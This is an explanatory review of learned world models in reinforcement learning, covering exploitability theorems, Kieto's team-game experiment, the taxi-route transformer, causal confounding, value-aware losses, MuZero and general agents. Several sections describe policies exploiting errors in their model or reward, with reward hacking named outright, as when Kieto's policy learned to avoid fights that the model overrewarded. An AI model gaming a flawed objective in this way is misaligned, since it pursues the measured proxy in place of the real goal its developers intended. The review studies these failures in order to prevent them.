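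The main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where a policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The theorem assumes that the set of policies under consideration includes at least one policy together with every slight adjustment of its probabilities. It excludes cases in which all policies have the same value, in the model or in reality. Under these conditions, any model that doesn't rank all the policies exactly as reality does must reverse the order of at least one pair. Its errors cannot all be milder ones, such as treating a few unequal policies as tied.

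For example, a policy might have two adjustable probabilities. In reality, its value rises at a rate of 3 with the first and 1 with the second, while in the model the rates are 2 and 1. Lowering the first probability by 0.01 and raising the second by 0.025 changes the predicted value by −0.02 + 0.025 = +0.005, but the real value by −0.03 + 0.025 = −0.005. Choosing the policy with the higher predicted value would therefore mean choosing the worse one.

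An adjustment of this kind exists whenever the two sets of rates are not in the same proportion. The model avoids reversals only if its proportions are right at every policy, and almost any error would make some of them wrong. The hardest part of the proof shows that if the proportions match throughout even a small region of policies, the model must rank all policies correctly.

The theorem still applies when only good policies are considered, because the policies within a fixed distance of the best one leave room for slight adjustments, however small that distance is. It also applies to policies that are almost deterministic. However, the reversals among good policies are limited in size. If every policy in the set is within 0.1 of the best real value, choosing the wrong one lowers the real value by at most 0.1.

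This argument doesn't work for a finite list of policies, because the policies can't be slightly adjusted. If they all have different values, a model will rank them correctly as long as its errors in estimating those values are less than half the smallest gap between them. A model with larger errors can misrank even a short list, as in the example with chances of 50% and 49%, where the model reversed the only two options.

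*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* addresses a narrower question about finite lists of policies, prompted by earlier work on reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its reward instead of its model. For almost any finite list, there is a flawed but safe reward, which changes the true ranking by creating or breaking ties but doesn't reverse any pair. The paper shows that this guarantee doesn't extend to models, using a counterexample with two states and three policies. Whatever the transitions, one policy earns a reward at every step, another never does, and the third falls in between. Every possible model therefore ranks the three identically, so no model has a flawed but safe ranking.

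This counterexample is odd because no model in it can mislead anyone. It shows that safe imperfect models don't always exist, but it doesn't show that short lists are dangerous. The paper leaves open which tasks and lists allow such models.

### Small reversals and the safe horizon

Since the theorem counts reversals of any size, the paper also defines a relaxed version. A model is exploitable by a margin m if it prefers one policy by more than m while reality prefers the other by more than m. For both to hold, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2m, so at least one of them must exceed m. The tight version of the simulation lemma rules this out when the effective horizon is short enough. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a one-step error of at most e, the longest safe horizon is

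H = ½ × [1 + m + √((1−m)² + 4m/e)].

For m = 1 and e = 0.01, this gives the 11 steps mentioned earlier. Reducing the error to 0.0001 extends the horizon only to 101 steps, so a model a hundred times as accurate allows planning about nine times as far ahead. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(m/e).

The guarantee applies only when the model's scores for two policies differ by at least m. If the gap is smaller, the definition allows the higher-scoring policy to be worse in reality by more than m, although the same bound on the errors limits the loss to 2m.

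The formula can also be far too cautious for a particular model. The paper gives two examples with three states and g = 0.9, where the highest possible return is 10. Both models had very large one-step errors. The first had an error of 0.81, but its largest actual reversal was 0.66, compared with the formula's limit of 8.8. The second had a smaller error, 0.64, but its largest reversal was bigger, at 4.35, compared with a limit of 8.5.

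The theorem also doesn't show whether an optimiser would ever find the reversed pair. If a model ranks two mediocre policies in the wrong order but still ranks the best one first, an agent that finds the best one loses nothing. The theorem doesn't cover continuous states, such as the joint angles of a robot, or tasks like Doom in which the agent observes only part of the state. It shows that exploitation is possible in almost every case it covers, but the harm depends on how large the reversals are and whether the search finds them.

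Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) note in *RENEW* that, in practice, policies mostly exploit a model where it is uncertain because it has little training data. They propose to correct the model in those regions by showing people pairs of imagined rollouts and asking which is more realistic. Asking which is more successful could make the model worse, since people might prefer a rollout in which the agent reaches its goal by passing through a wall. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons focused on uncertain regions raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while comparisons chosen without this focus raised it to 93.2%. They measured the model's accuracy and uncertainty in this experiment, but did not test whether policies stopped exploiting it.

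### Imagined reward and real wins

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, measured exploitation in a much larger game than Ha and Schmidhuber's. Two teams of five heroes fight over towers and finally each other's base, in games of up to 6,000 time steps. Kieto trained a policy for one team entirely inside a learned model, on imagined episodes of 1,400 steps, compared with the 15 to 20 steps that comparable agents typically imagine. Kieto used real games against a fixed opponent only to test the policy and collect data for the model.

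In two runs, the policy repeatedly climbed to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then collapsed to eight or fewer after another four to six training updates. During a collapse, the reward in the model had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins, and no other quantity that Kieto measured inside the model did much better. Kills and deaths in real games were far more informative, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82 with wins. Both fell during a collapse because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The model rewarded safe play too much and, together with a penalty for dying, this made avoiding fights look worthwhile.

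The model predicted about the right number of tower falls on its original data, but 1.79 times the real number in games played by Kieto's final policy. After 200 steps, its errors about the health of heroes and towers were larger than if it had predicted no change.

Kieto stopped the collapses by removing the penalty for dying and keeping the policy close to the version that had done best in real games. Kieto also kept retraining the model on the policy's latest games, which reduced the predicted number of tower falls to 1.16 times the real number. The final policy won 70.2% of 600 real games, up from 33.7% before these changes. To isolate the effect of the better model, Kieto ran the same training in both the old and the retrained model. The policy trained in the old model won 49.0% of its games, and the one trained in the retrained model won 58.2%.

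These wins all came from one side of the map, but the opponent also won no games from the other side when it played against itself. The full procedure took about 46,000 real games, most of them used to decide which version of the policy to keep.

Even in the retrained model, heroes died less than half as often as in real games. When playing real games, the final policy took too many risks and lost 3.3 heroes for each one it killed. Kieto suspects that the policy was reckless because the model underpredicted deaths, but has not yet tested this by correcting the model's death rate.

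## Correct next steps without a correct map: the taxi-route transformer

The models of Doom and of Kieto's team game made visible mistakes about what happens next. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan. The problem with these models was less obvious because they got almost every next step right but failed after an unusual turn.

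Each training sequence contained a start, a destination and a list of directions such as north or southeast. The network learned to predict the next direction and never received a map. Strictly speaking, it predicts a driver's behaviour, not the state that follows an action. But to propose only legal turns, it seems to need to track the taxi's position and know which streets leave each of the 4,580 intersections. Researchers call this an implicit world model.

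Vafa and colleagues trained one transformer on each of three sets of routes: 2.9 million shortest paths, 31 million "noisy" shortest paths computed after randomly changing the street lengths, and 91 million random walks. On new trips, between 96% and 99% of the three models' routes were legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest possible.

### Compression and distinction

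A high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence that a model has learned the state of a game. Suppose two players drop disks into seven columns that hold 1,000 disks each, and play until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two positions may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before they differ, so a test has to compare long continuations to check whether a model can tell them apart.

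Vafa and colleagues proposed two such tests. They count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every step in it a probability above 1%.

The *sequence compression* test compares the model's behavior after two different routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both, so the model should accept the same ones after each. The score is the share of cases in which the test finds no discrepancy.

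*Sequence distinction* uses two routes that lead to different situations, so some continuations are legal after the first route but not after the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the continuations the model separates in this way that are in fact legal only after the first route.

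The last two columns of the table show the share of routes that were legal when, at each step, a random legal turn replaced the model's choice with a probability of 1% or 75%. The destination always remained reachable.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | 1% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | ~100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
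| Noisy shortest paths | ~100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | ~100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

The shortest-path training routes average about 38 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn means that roughly 32% of them would include at least one. The share of legal routes fell by 30 percentage points, from 99% to 69%, which suggests that a single detour usually made a route fail.

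Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could, but the map still contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

Random walks probably helped because they include turns that a sensible driver would avoid. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa gives this explanation for the board game Othello, where a model trained on synthetic games did far better on both tests than one trained on championship games. Quantity alone doesn't explain the difference, although the random walks were also the largest dataset. The noisy shortest paths provided more than ten times as many routes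 as the plain ones, but a larger network trained on them was no more robust to detours. Random behaviour can still miss rules that rarely come into play.

### A good map and a lost driver

The strange map doesn't prove that the network itself contains a strange map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and found a pattern of activity for each intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, these patterns identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy. Beckmann and colleagues then edited the activity to place the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination. The model chose the right move from the new position in 93% of 200 scenes, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the edit used a random intersection's pattern. The model therefore has a good map and uses it to choose its moves.

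The transformer makes errors when it loses track of the taxi's location. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, and the signal for the current one weakens when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. This happens in 0.1% of training states but in 5.4% of states on the kind of trips used to draw the map. Another intersection's pattern can then dominate and cause an illegal turn. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of legal trips rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

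They also question what the compression test measures. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the network had correctly located both routes at the shared intersection, yet 94 pairs failed the test because of errors during the continuation. Moving the destination farther away lengthened the continuations and lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17, although the network still located the starting point correctly in nearly every case.

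A later replication also weakens the evidence for a link between compression and robustness. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained models on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. A standard transformer had a compression score of 0.65 and produced legal routes 85% of the time with 75% detours. Training it to also predict its own next internal state raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%. But a model trained to predict several turns at once also reached 95%, with a compression score of only 0.64, and another variant reached 87% with a score of 0.32. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found, however, that predicting several turns improved compression on the taxi task but slightly reduced distinction precision.

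The original criticism applies better to the models trained on shortest paths. By the same 90% standard, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17% in the noisy one. Both models represented the direction of the destination, which is useful as long as every driver heads towards it. When the researchers forced the least likely legal turn 75% of the time, almost none of these models' trips succeeded. Recorded human behaviour is usually purposeful too, so it resembles these training routes more than it resembles random walks.

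Chess models have a similar weakness. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) had models continue games from 1,000 openings against opponents designed to expose errors in the rules they had learned. For most models, at least one opponent succeeded nearly every time.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

In a follow-up on planetary motion, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions in new systems were almost exact, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which is proportional to

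m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Using software that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, they analyzed the model's output on five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all wrong. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions.

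The study also suggests that such models instead learn which moves are legal, which is all they need to predict the next one. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models to output the board, the boards often contained errors but allowed the same legal moves as the real ones.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the orbit model. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, so the network had to learn which positions are close together. They used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training to limit compounding errors, and varied how many past positions the network could use. With two past positions, the network's internal activity encoded the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). With 100, it encoded the force less well (about 0.9) but the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly.

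The network with the longer history predicted positions more accurately but represented force less well. An ellipse is enough to predict where an undisturbed planet will go, but not where a spacecraft will go after it fires its engine, because that changes the ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based model would work better in unfamiliar situations.

### Observed and imposed actions

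A model can predict recorded behaviour accurately and still be wrong about what would happen if the agent did something else. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) explains that even a model that takes actions as inputs can learn to ignore them. If the recorded agent always takes the same action in some state, the state alone is enough to predict what comes next. A model that ignores the action then predicts the records as accurately as one that has learned the action's true effect.

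Nam and colleagues tested for this by keeping the state fixed, replacing the recorded action with others and measuring how much the prediction changed. In four environments, the prediction changed less where the experts' goals left them little choice of action. In one, the agent has to push a block, so the experts nearly always move towards it. A model trained on that behaviour did badly when the task was to avoid the block, although it had seen all the positions and movements separately.

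Untried combinations don't always cause failure. When Nam and colleagues gave models the exact state instead of images, planning stayed as good or improved in new tasks involving only free movement. It got worse in tasks requiring contact with objects, where prediction errors often grew ten- to a thousandfold.

A different problem arises when the records do contain the action, but whoever chose it had information that the model lacks. Suppose a main road is clear on 80% of days. Drivers then take it and arrive in 20 minutes. On the other 20% it is blocked, and they take a bypass, which takes 30 minutes. The main road would have taken 60. The average recorded trip therefore takes

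0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 22 minutes.

A model that sees only the route predicts 20 minutes for the main road and 30 for the bypass. It is exactly right about every recorded trip, and would be right about any number of new trips by the same drivers. A planner that uses it recommends the main road every day, and the average trip then takes

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28 minutes.

The model learned the average time when drivers chose the main road, which they did only on clear days. This average, written E(time | main road), is 20 minutes. The planner needed the average time if it sent drivers down the main road regardless of conditions, written E(time | do(main road)), which is 28 minutes. More records of the same kind would not reduce the difference.

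*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with the same structure. An agent that enters a forest is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly. Hugging the teddy bear gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. If the agent has mostly hugged teddy bears and run from grizzlies, a model that doesn't take the type of bear as an input predicts a reward of almost 1 for entering the forest and hugging. The true average is 0.25. The planner therefore chooses the forest, although staying home gives 0.6 and even the best behaviour in the forest averages only 0.5.

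Rezende and colleagues also generated 500 random policies for the forest and calculated what a perfectly trained model would learn from each. The better the recorded policy, the more unrealistically optimistic this kind of model's predictions were, because records of skilled behaviour don't show the dangers it avoids.

*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same risk beyond toy examples, in language-model agents built from several modules, where hidden factors can influence both the choice of action and its outcome. *Do-JEPA* (2026) notes that prediction error doesn't reveal the problem. In its synthetic benchmark, the model with the lowest error had no representation of where an action enters the system.

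### What the records would need

Correcting the prediction doesn't always correct the decision. After enough trips on the planner's advice, a retrained model would predict 28 minutes for the main road. If the bypass takes 30 minutes every day, the planner would still recommend the main road. If there were also a train that always took 25 minutes, the correction would make the planner switch to it. But to get back to 22 minutes, the planner has to know each day whether the road is blocked.

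Even if the road's condition is added to the model's inputs, the records contain no 60-minute trip, because no driver ever took the main road when it was blocked. A model that predicts 20 minutes for the main road in all conditions therefore still fits the records perfectly. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) states both that the data must cover the actions in question and that there must be a valid argument for reading the recorded outcomes as effects of those actions.

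Rezende and colleagues meet both requirements by changing how the agent collects data. The agent records the action it intends to take, then sometimes takes a random one instead, and the model receives both the intended and the actual action as inputs. In the driving example, a driver who intends to take the bypass evidently knows about the blockage. If a few of these drivers take the main road anyway, the records will include its 60-minute travel time on such days. The planner can then follow the driver's intention and bring the average back to 22 minutes. In a small version of Pac-Man, planning with such a model earned more reward than planning with an uncorrected one, though both learned from the same policy's data. The method requires some drivers to spend an hour on the blocked road, and it can't be applied to existing records.

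## Training the model on values instead of observations: value equivalence and MuZero

Besides collecting better data, researchers can improve the decisions made with a world model by changing the loss to penalise errors only to the extent that they affect decisions. This is called decision-aware model learning, and it is the most direct response to objective mismatch. The best-known example is MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and Atari games using a model that was not trained to predict what the board or screen will look like.

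### From predicted states to predicted values

A planner that works with values needs the model for only one calculation. It estimates the value of an action as

reward + g × (average value of the next state),

and the model supplies the probabilities for the average. If those probabilities are wrong but the average comes out right, the estimate is still right. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore called likelihood training "an overkill" and proposed a loss that depends on the value function. For a given state and action, let P be the true probabilities of the next states, M the model's probabilities and V the value function. The value-aware loss is

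[ Σ (P(s′) − M(s′)) × V(s′) ]²,

where the sum runs over all next states s′. Training minimises the average of this loss over the recorded situations.

Suppose an action leads to state A, worth 10, or state B, worth 0, with equal probability, and never to state C, worth 5. A model that always predicts C is wrong about every observation. Its total-variation error is 1, the largest possible, and its log-likelihood is minus infinity because it assigns zero probability to the outcomes that occur. But it predicts the correct average value, 5, so its value-aware loss is zero. A planner that compares average values will treat this action exactly as it would with the true probabilities.

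By the same reasoning as in the simulation lemma, a sufficiently accurate model also does well on this loss. Likelihood training can therefore get the values right, but it can require far more accuracy than the planner needs. In an extreme example from Farahmand's *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (2018), all states have the same value, so every model has a value-aware loss of zero, however wrong its predictions are. The choice of loss matters most when no available model is fully correct, because the loss then determines which errors remain after training.

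But V is unknown during training because the planner has not yet computed it. For each situation, the original method therefore uses whichever value function in a chosen set makes the loss largest. This is cautious, but it gives up some of the advantage of training on values. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) considers the set of all functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance between states. The largest gap between the averages then equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalizes this to a limit of L, for which the loss is L² times the squared distance.

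If A, B and C lie on a line at positions 10, 0 and 5, the model that always predicts C has a Wasserstein distance of 5 from the truth. Its loss is zero for the actual value function but 25 in the worst case, which is a function that gives A and B the same value and C a value 5 lower.

Farahmand's later method, IterVAML, avoids the worst case by using the value functions that the planner produces. The planner takes the immediate reward as its first estimate of value and improves it by applying the formula above repeatedly. Each update requires only the average of the latest estimate at the next state, so the algorithm refits the model before each update to get that average right. However, early estimates can be poor, especially when rewards are rare, and they are then of little use for fitting the model.

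### Why fewer models qualify as the requirements grow

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. They start with a set of policies and a set of functions, each of which assigns a number to every state. Two models are *value equivalent* for these sets if, for every policy and function, both give the same result for

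average reward + g × average value of the next state,

when the policy chooses the action and the function supplies the values. If a model is value equivalent to the real environment for all the policies and functions that a planner uses, the planner can't do better with a perfect model. The developer is then free to choose whichever equivalent model is easiest to learn.

Each additional function adds a requirement, as the example with A, B and C shows. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that the model gives to the three states, which must add up to 1. To predict the right average value, the model has to satisfy

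10a + 5c = 5,

which means that a and b both equal (1−c)/2. The acceptable models form a line from the truth, where c = 0, to the model that always predicts C, where c = 1.

If a new task makes C worth 0 and leaves A and B unchanged, it adds the requirement 10a = 5, so a must be ½ and c must be 0. Only the true model meets both requirements. The model that always predicts C now gives the action a value of 0, although its true value is still 5. If the agent could take a guaranteed reward of 3 instead, it would do so and lose 2 on average. On the old task, the same model would have led it to choose correctly between the two.

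The same thing happens in larger environments. With 100 states, a model has 100 probabilities for each state and action, and each independent function supplies one equation. About 100 independent functions are enough to rule out every model except the true one, provided that the policies together try every action in every state. Functions that are weighted sums of earlier ones add no new requirement. Grimm and colleagues show that if the requirement covers all policies and all functions, only the perfect model meets it, or no model does if the developer's type of model can't represent the truth.

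Most of those functions are not the value function of any policy, so a planner for a single task doesn't need them. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires only that each policy has the same value in the model as in reality, counting all future rewards. Many inaccurate models can meet this weaker requirement even when it covers every policy, and planning in any of them still yields an optimal policy. In a gridworld with four rooms, for example, one such model contained many diagonal moves that the real environment doesn't allow, but their effects on value cancelled out.

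The requirement only needs to cover all deterministic policies, those that always take the same action in a given state. Leaving out even one removes the guarantee, because that policy might be the only optimal one and the model might underestimate its value.

This weaker requirement applies to a single reward function. If A, B and C end the episode with rewards of 10, 0 and 5, the value of each is the same under every policy, so the model that always predicts C meets the requirement for all policies. That model fails if the reward for C changes. Matching values under more policies therefore doesn't prepare a model for a new task.

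### MuZero's three targets

MuZero has three trained parts. The first turns an observation into a *latent state*, a list of numbers with no prescribed meaning. The second takes a latent state and an action and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The third takes a latent state and predicts its value and a *policy prior*, which assigns a probability to each action.

To choose a move, MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores imagined futures one branch at a time. At each point, the search takes the action with the highest score:

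estimated value + k × prior × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this action),

where k changes slowly as the search goes on. The second term is large for actions that the prior favours and the search has rarely tried. MuZero then picks its real move according to how often the search visited each option.

During training, MuZero encodes the first observation of a recorded stretch of play and runs its model forward along the recorded actions. At each step, the loss compares the model's predictions with three targets:

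- For the reward, the target is the reward that the agent actually received.
- For the policy, it is the share of visits that the search gave to each action.
- For the value, it is the sum of the real discounted rewards over the next several steps, plus the search's estimate of the value after that.

MuZero's training loss has no term that compares a predicted latent state with a later observation, so the model can discard anything that doesn't help it predict rewards, values and the moves its search selects. Trained this way, MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi, although AlphaZero planned with the true rules of each game.

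Grimm and colleagues show that, under a mild smoothness assumption, a simplified version of MuZero's loss sets an upper limit on the model's error about the value of one policy, the one that collected the data. Their theory's guarantee of optimal planning, however, requires correct values for all deterministic policies. They tried to narrow this gap by also training the model on the values of stored past policies, which slightly improved the median score on 57 Atari games.

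### What MuZero's model gets wrong

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how accurate the learned model is beyond that one policy. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the discounted reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the same sequence earned in the real environment.

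The first test used each agent's own behaviour, which should be the easiest case. Predictions over short horizons were nearly exact, but the errors grew steadily as the horizon approached the length used in training (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policies that had collected their data.

He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. The pattern seemed to grow clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's behaviour became less varied.

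Unlikely sequences include many that no sensible agent would try, so errors about them might not matter. To test more relevant policies, He and colleagues used each saved model to evaluate the same agent's policies from earlier and later in training. Each model was most accurate about the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies. This limits how much planning can help, because searching longer won't improve decisions if the model doesn't assign a higher value to a better policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for the rewards of different policies to diverge.

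The next experiment tested planning directly. He et al. ran the search in both the learned model and the true environment, once with the policy prior and once with a uniform prior that favours no action. They also replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts so that the result would depend on the model.

| | Learned model with uniform prior | Learned model with policy prior |
|---|---|---|
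| Cart Pole | Works to some degree, but far worse than the true model | Better than the prior alone, given enough search |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Better than the prior alone, given enough search |
| Breakout | Fails completely | No better than the prior alone |

Even where planning with the learned model improved on the prior, the improvement was much smaller than with the true model.

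A prior is usually used to save time, since a search with a good model and unlimited time would find the best action without one. If that were its only role, more search should close the gap between guided and unguided planning, but with the learned model the gap did not close quickly. He and colleagues suggest that the prior also keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate, because it imitates the behaviour that produced the training data. On Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps, the sequences explored with the policy prior had smaller value errors than those explored with the uniform prior, which supports this explanation.

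MuZero's strong play can therefore hide the weakness of its model. The prior protects the agent against the kind of model exploitation seen in the Doom experiment, where nothing kept the policy near familiar situations, but it also makes the search less likely to find a good action to which the prior assigns a low probability.

He and colleagues speculate that the model may help less as a simulator than as a way to train better value and policy networks. However, when their agents planned as usual, with the value network, they did substantially better throughout training than with the prior alone. Some of that gain may come from the value network. The test without it also made the model's task harder than usual.

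He and colleagues didn't test a model trained to predict observations, so their results don't show that training on values caused the errors. Such a model would also have seen few examples of unlikely actions. He and colleagues suggest that observations might help a model generalise when data are scarce, because observations provide more information per step than rewards and values do. Their experiments also don't show how the model behaves in Go or chess.

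### Losses that reward false certainty

MuZero's model predicts a single next latent state even if the environment is random, but in principle this needn't distort its values. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that a deterministic model can predict the next state's average value exactly if the states form a connected space and both values and transition probabilities vary continuously over it. As in the example with C, if values change without jumps from 0 to 10, some state in between must be worth exactly the average.

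The trouble arises when the model itself is random, whether or not the environment is. Developers may want a random model because, for instance, they are building on a language model, which produces its output by sampling. The value-aware loss compares two averages, but common implementations compare the value of one sampled prediction with the value of one recorded next state. The average squared difference between these two samples is

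(difference between the averages)² + variance of the model's values + variance of the real values.

Training can't change the last term, but it can shrink the second term by making the model less random, even if the first term then grows.

Suppose that the action now leads to A with probability 60% and otherwise to B, so its average value is 6. The loss is 0 when the model's sampled prediction matches the sampled outcome and 10² = 100 when it doesn't. The correct model's prediction differs from the outcome 48% of the time, for an average loss of 48. A model that always predicts A is wrong only 40% of the time, for an average loss of 40. Minimizing this loss would therefore favor the second model, which values the action at 10. An agent using that model would choose this action over one with a certain value of 8, even though this action is worth only 6 on average.

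Voelcker and colleagues call such a loss uncalibrated, because the model that minimises it can be wrong even with unlimited data. They correct it by drawing at least two predictions from the model, estimating the variance of their values and subtracting that variance from the loss. In the example, the variance is 24 for the correct model and 0 for the model that always predicts A. The correct model then has the lower loss, at 24 compared with 40.

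MuZero-style losses have a second problem with random models because they train the value function along with the model. They adjust the value of the predicted state to match the rewards that followed the real one. Even if the model's probabilities are perfect, it will often predict A when the outcome was B, or B when it was A. The learned values of both states then drift toward the average of 6, and the planner can no longer distinguish the good state from the bad one. Subtracting the variance doesn't solve this, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend learning the values separately by a standard method.

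The corrected version of IterVAML reliably had the lowest error, ahead of likelihood training, when estimating the value of a fixed policy in small, randomly generated environments, except when the environment was nearly deterministic. In seven difficult control tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, the correction clearly improved performance with the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid tasks but made less difference on the dog tasks. A deterministic model did best on the humanoid tasks, while stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic.

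### Results against likelihood training

Value-aware training helps most when the model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues (2020) compared it with likelihood training in the four-room gridworld, a simple catching game and cart-pole, using models of varying capacity. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, and their advantage was especially large when capacity was most limited.

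Grimm and colleagues also prove that likelihood training can fail to select an available value-equivalent model. Suppose, in the original example with equal chances, that a developer can choose only between a model that always predicts C and one that predicts A 60% of the time and B otherwise. Likelihood training selects the second, which values the action at 6, whereas the value-aware loss selects the first, which gets the value exactly right.

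Early results with larger neural networks were less encouraging. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites negative results from other researchers on two simulated control tasks, one of which was balancing a pendulum. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a compromise that keeps the ordinary squared error on states but weights it by the gradient of the current value function, so errors count more in directions where value changes steeply. These weights serve the same purpose as the relevance weights in the gridworld of Wang and colleagues, but the agent estimates them as it learns, so their accuracy depends on the accuracy of its current value function.

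Another approach is to add a second loss. *λ-models* (2023) notes that decision-aware losses can be insufficient for stable learning, especially in continuous environments. Voelcker and colleagues found that IterVAML was stable on its own with a modern network design, but it achieved non-trivial performance on the humanoid tasks only with an added loss for predicting the next latent state. The combined method partly returns to predicting what happens next, although it predicts a learned summary rather than the raw observation.

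The two losses can conflict. In a random environment, the added loss pulls a deterministic model toward the average of the possible next latent states. The value of that average state equals the average value only if value is a linear function of the latent state, plus a constant. If the latent states for A and B average to a state with value 2, the added loss pulls the model toward that state, while the value-aware loss requires a state with value 5.

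Eysenbach and colleagues go further in *Mismatched No More* and train the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the expected return. A classifier learns to distinguish real transitions from predicted ones. Training pushes the model toward transitions that the classifier rates as realistic and pushes the policy away from states where the model's predictions are rated unrealistic. This discourages the policy from exploiting the model's mistakes. A practical algorithm loosely based on this bound performed about as well as earlier model-based methods, and better on some tasks where exploration was hard.

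Across these studies, value-aware training has outperformed maximum-likelihood training mostly in small environments or with small models. Voelcker and colleagues' larger experiments compare value-aware losses with one another, so they don't show how a model trained only on likelihood would have done. MuZero's results in games show that a model can support excellent play without predicting observations, but they don't show that predicting observations would have made the same system play worse.

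### What a general agent has to know

An agent with only one task can perform well using a model that is wrong about everything irrelevant to that task. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have a more broadly accurate model. Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can reconstruct an accurate model of its environment, even if the agent was never designed to have one.

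The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, in which the agent can see the full state and can reach any state from any other. A goal is a series of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such series. The number of subgoals in the longest series is the goal's depth, n. The agent must achieve every goal up to that depth with a probability of at least 1−d times the best possible, where d is its failure rate. An observer can then recover the probability p of any transition with an error of at most

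√( 2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−d)) ).

For p = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the error in p is at most 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. Even if the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 101.

The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two bets. Suppose a door opens with an unknown probability when a robot pushes it. An observer tells the robot that it succeeds if it presses a left button and the door then opens at most 60 times in 100 pushes, or if it presses a right button and the door then opens more than 60 times. A competent robot presses the button for the likelier result. The observer repeats this with other numbers in place of 60 and notes where the robot switches buttons. If it switches at about 70, the door opens on about 70% of pushes.

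The theorem requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at all goals that concern only the next state without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. The guarantee is also weak for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the error at a goal depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 can be nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability itself. A generally competent agent may therefore know nothing about an unlikely accident.

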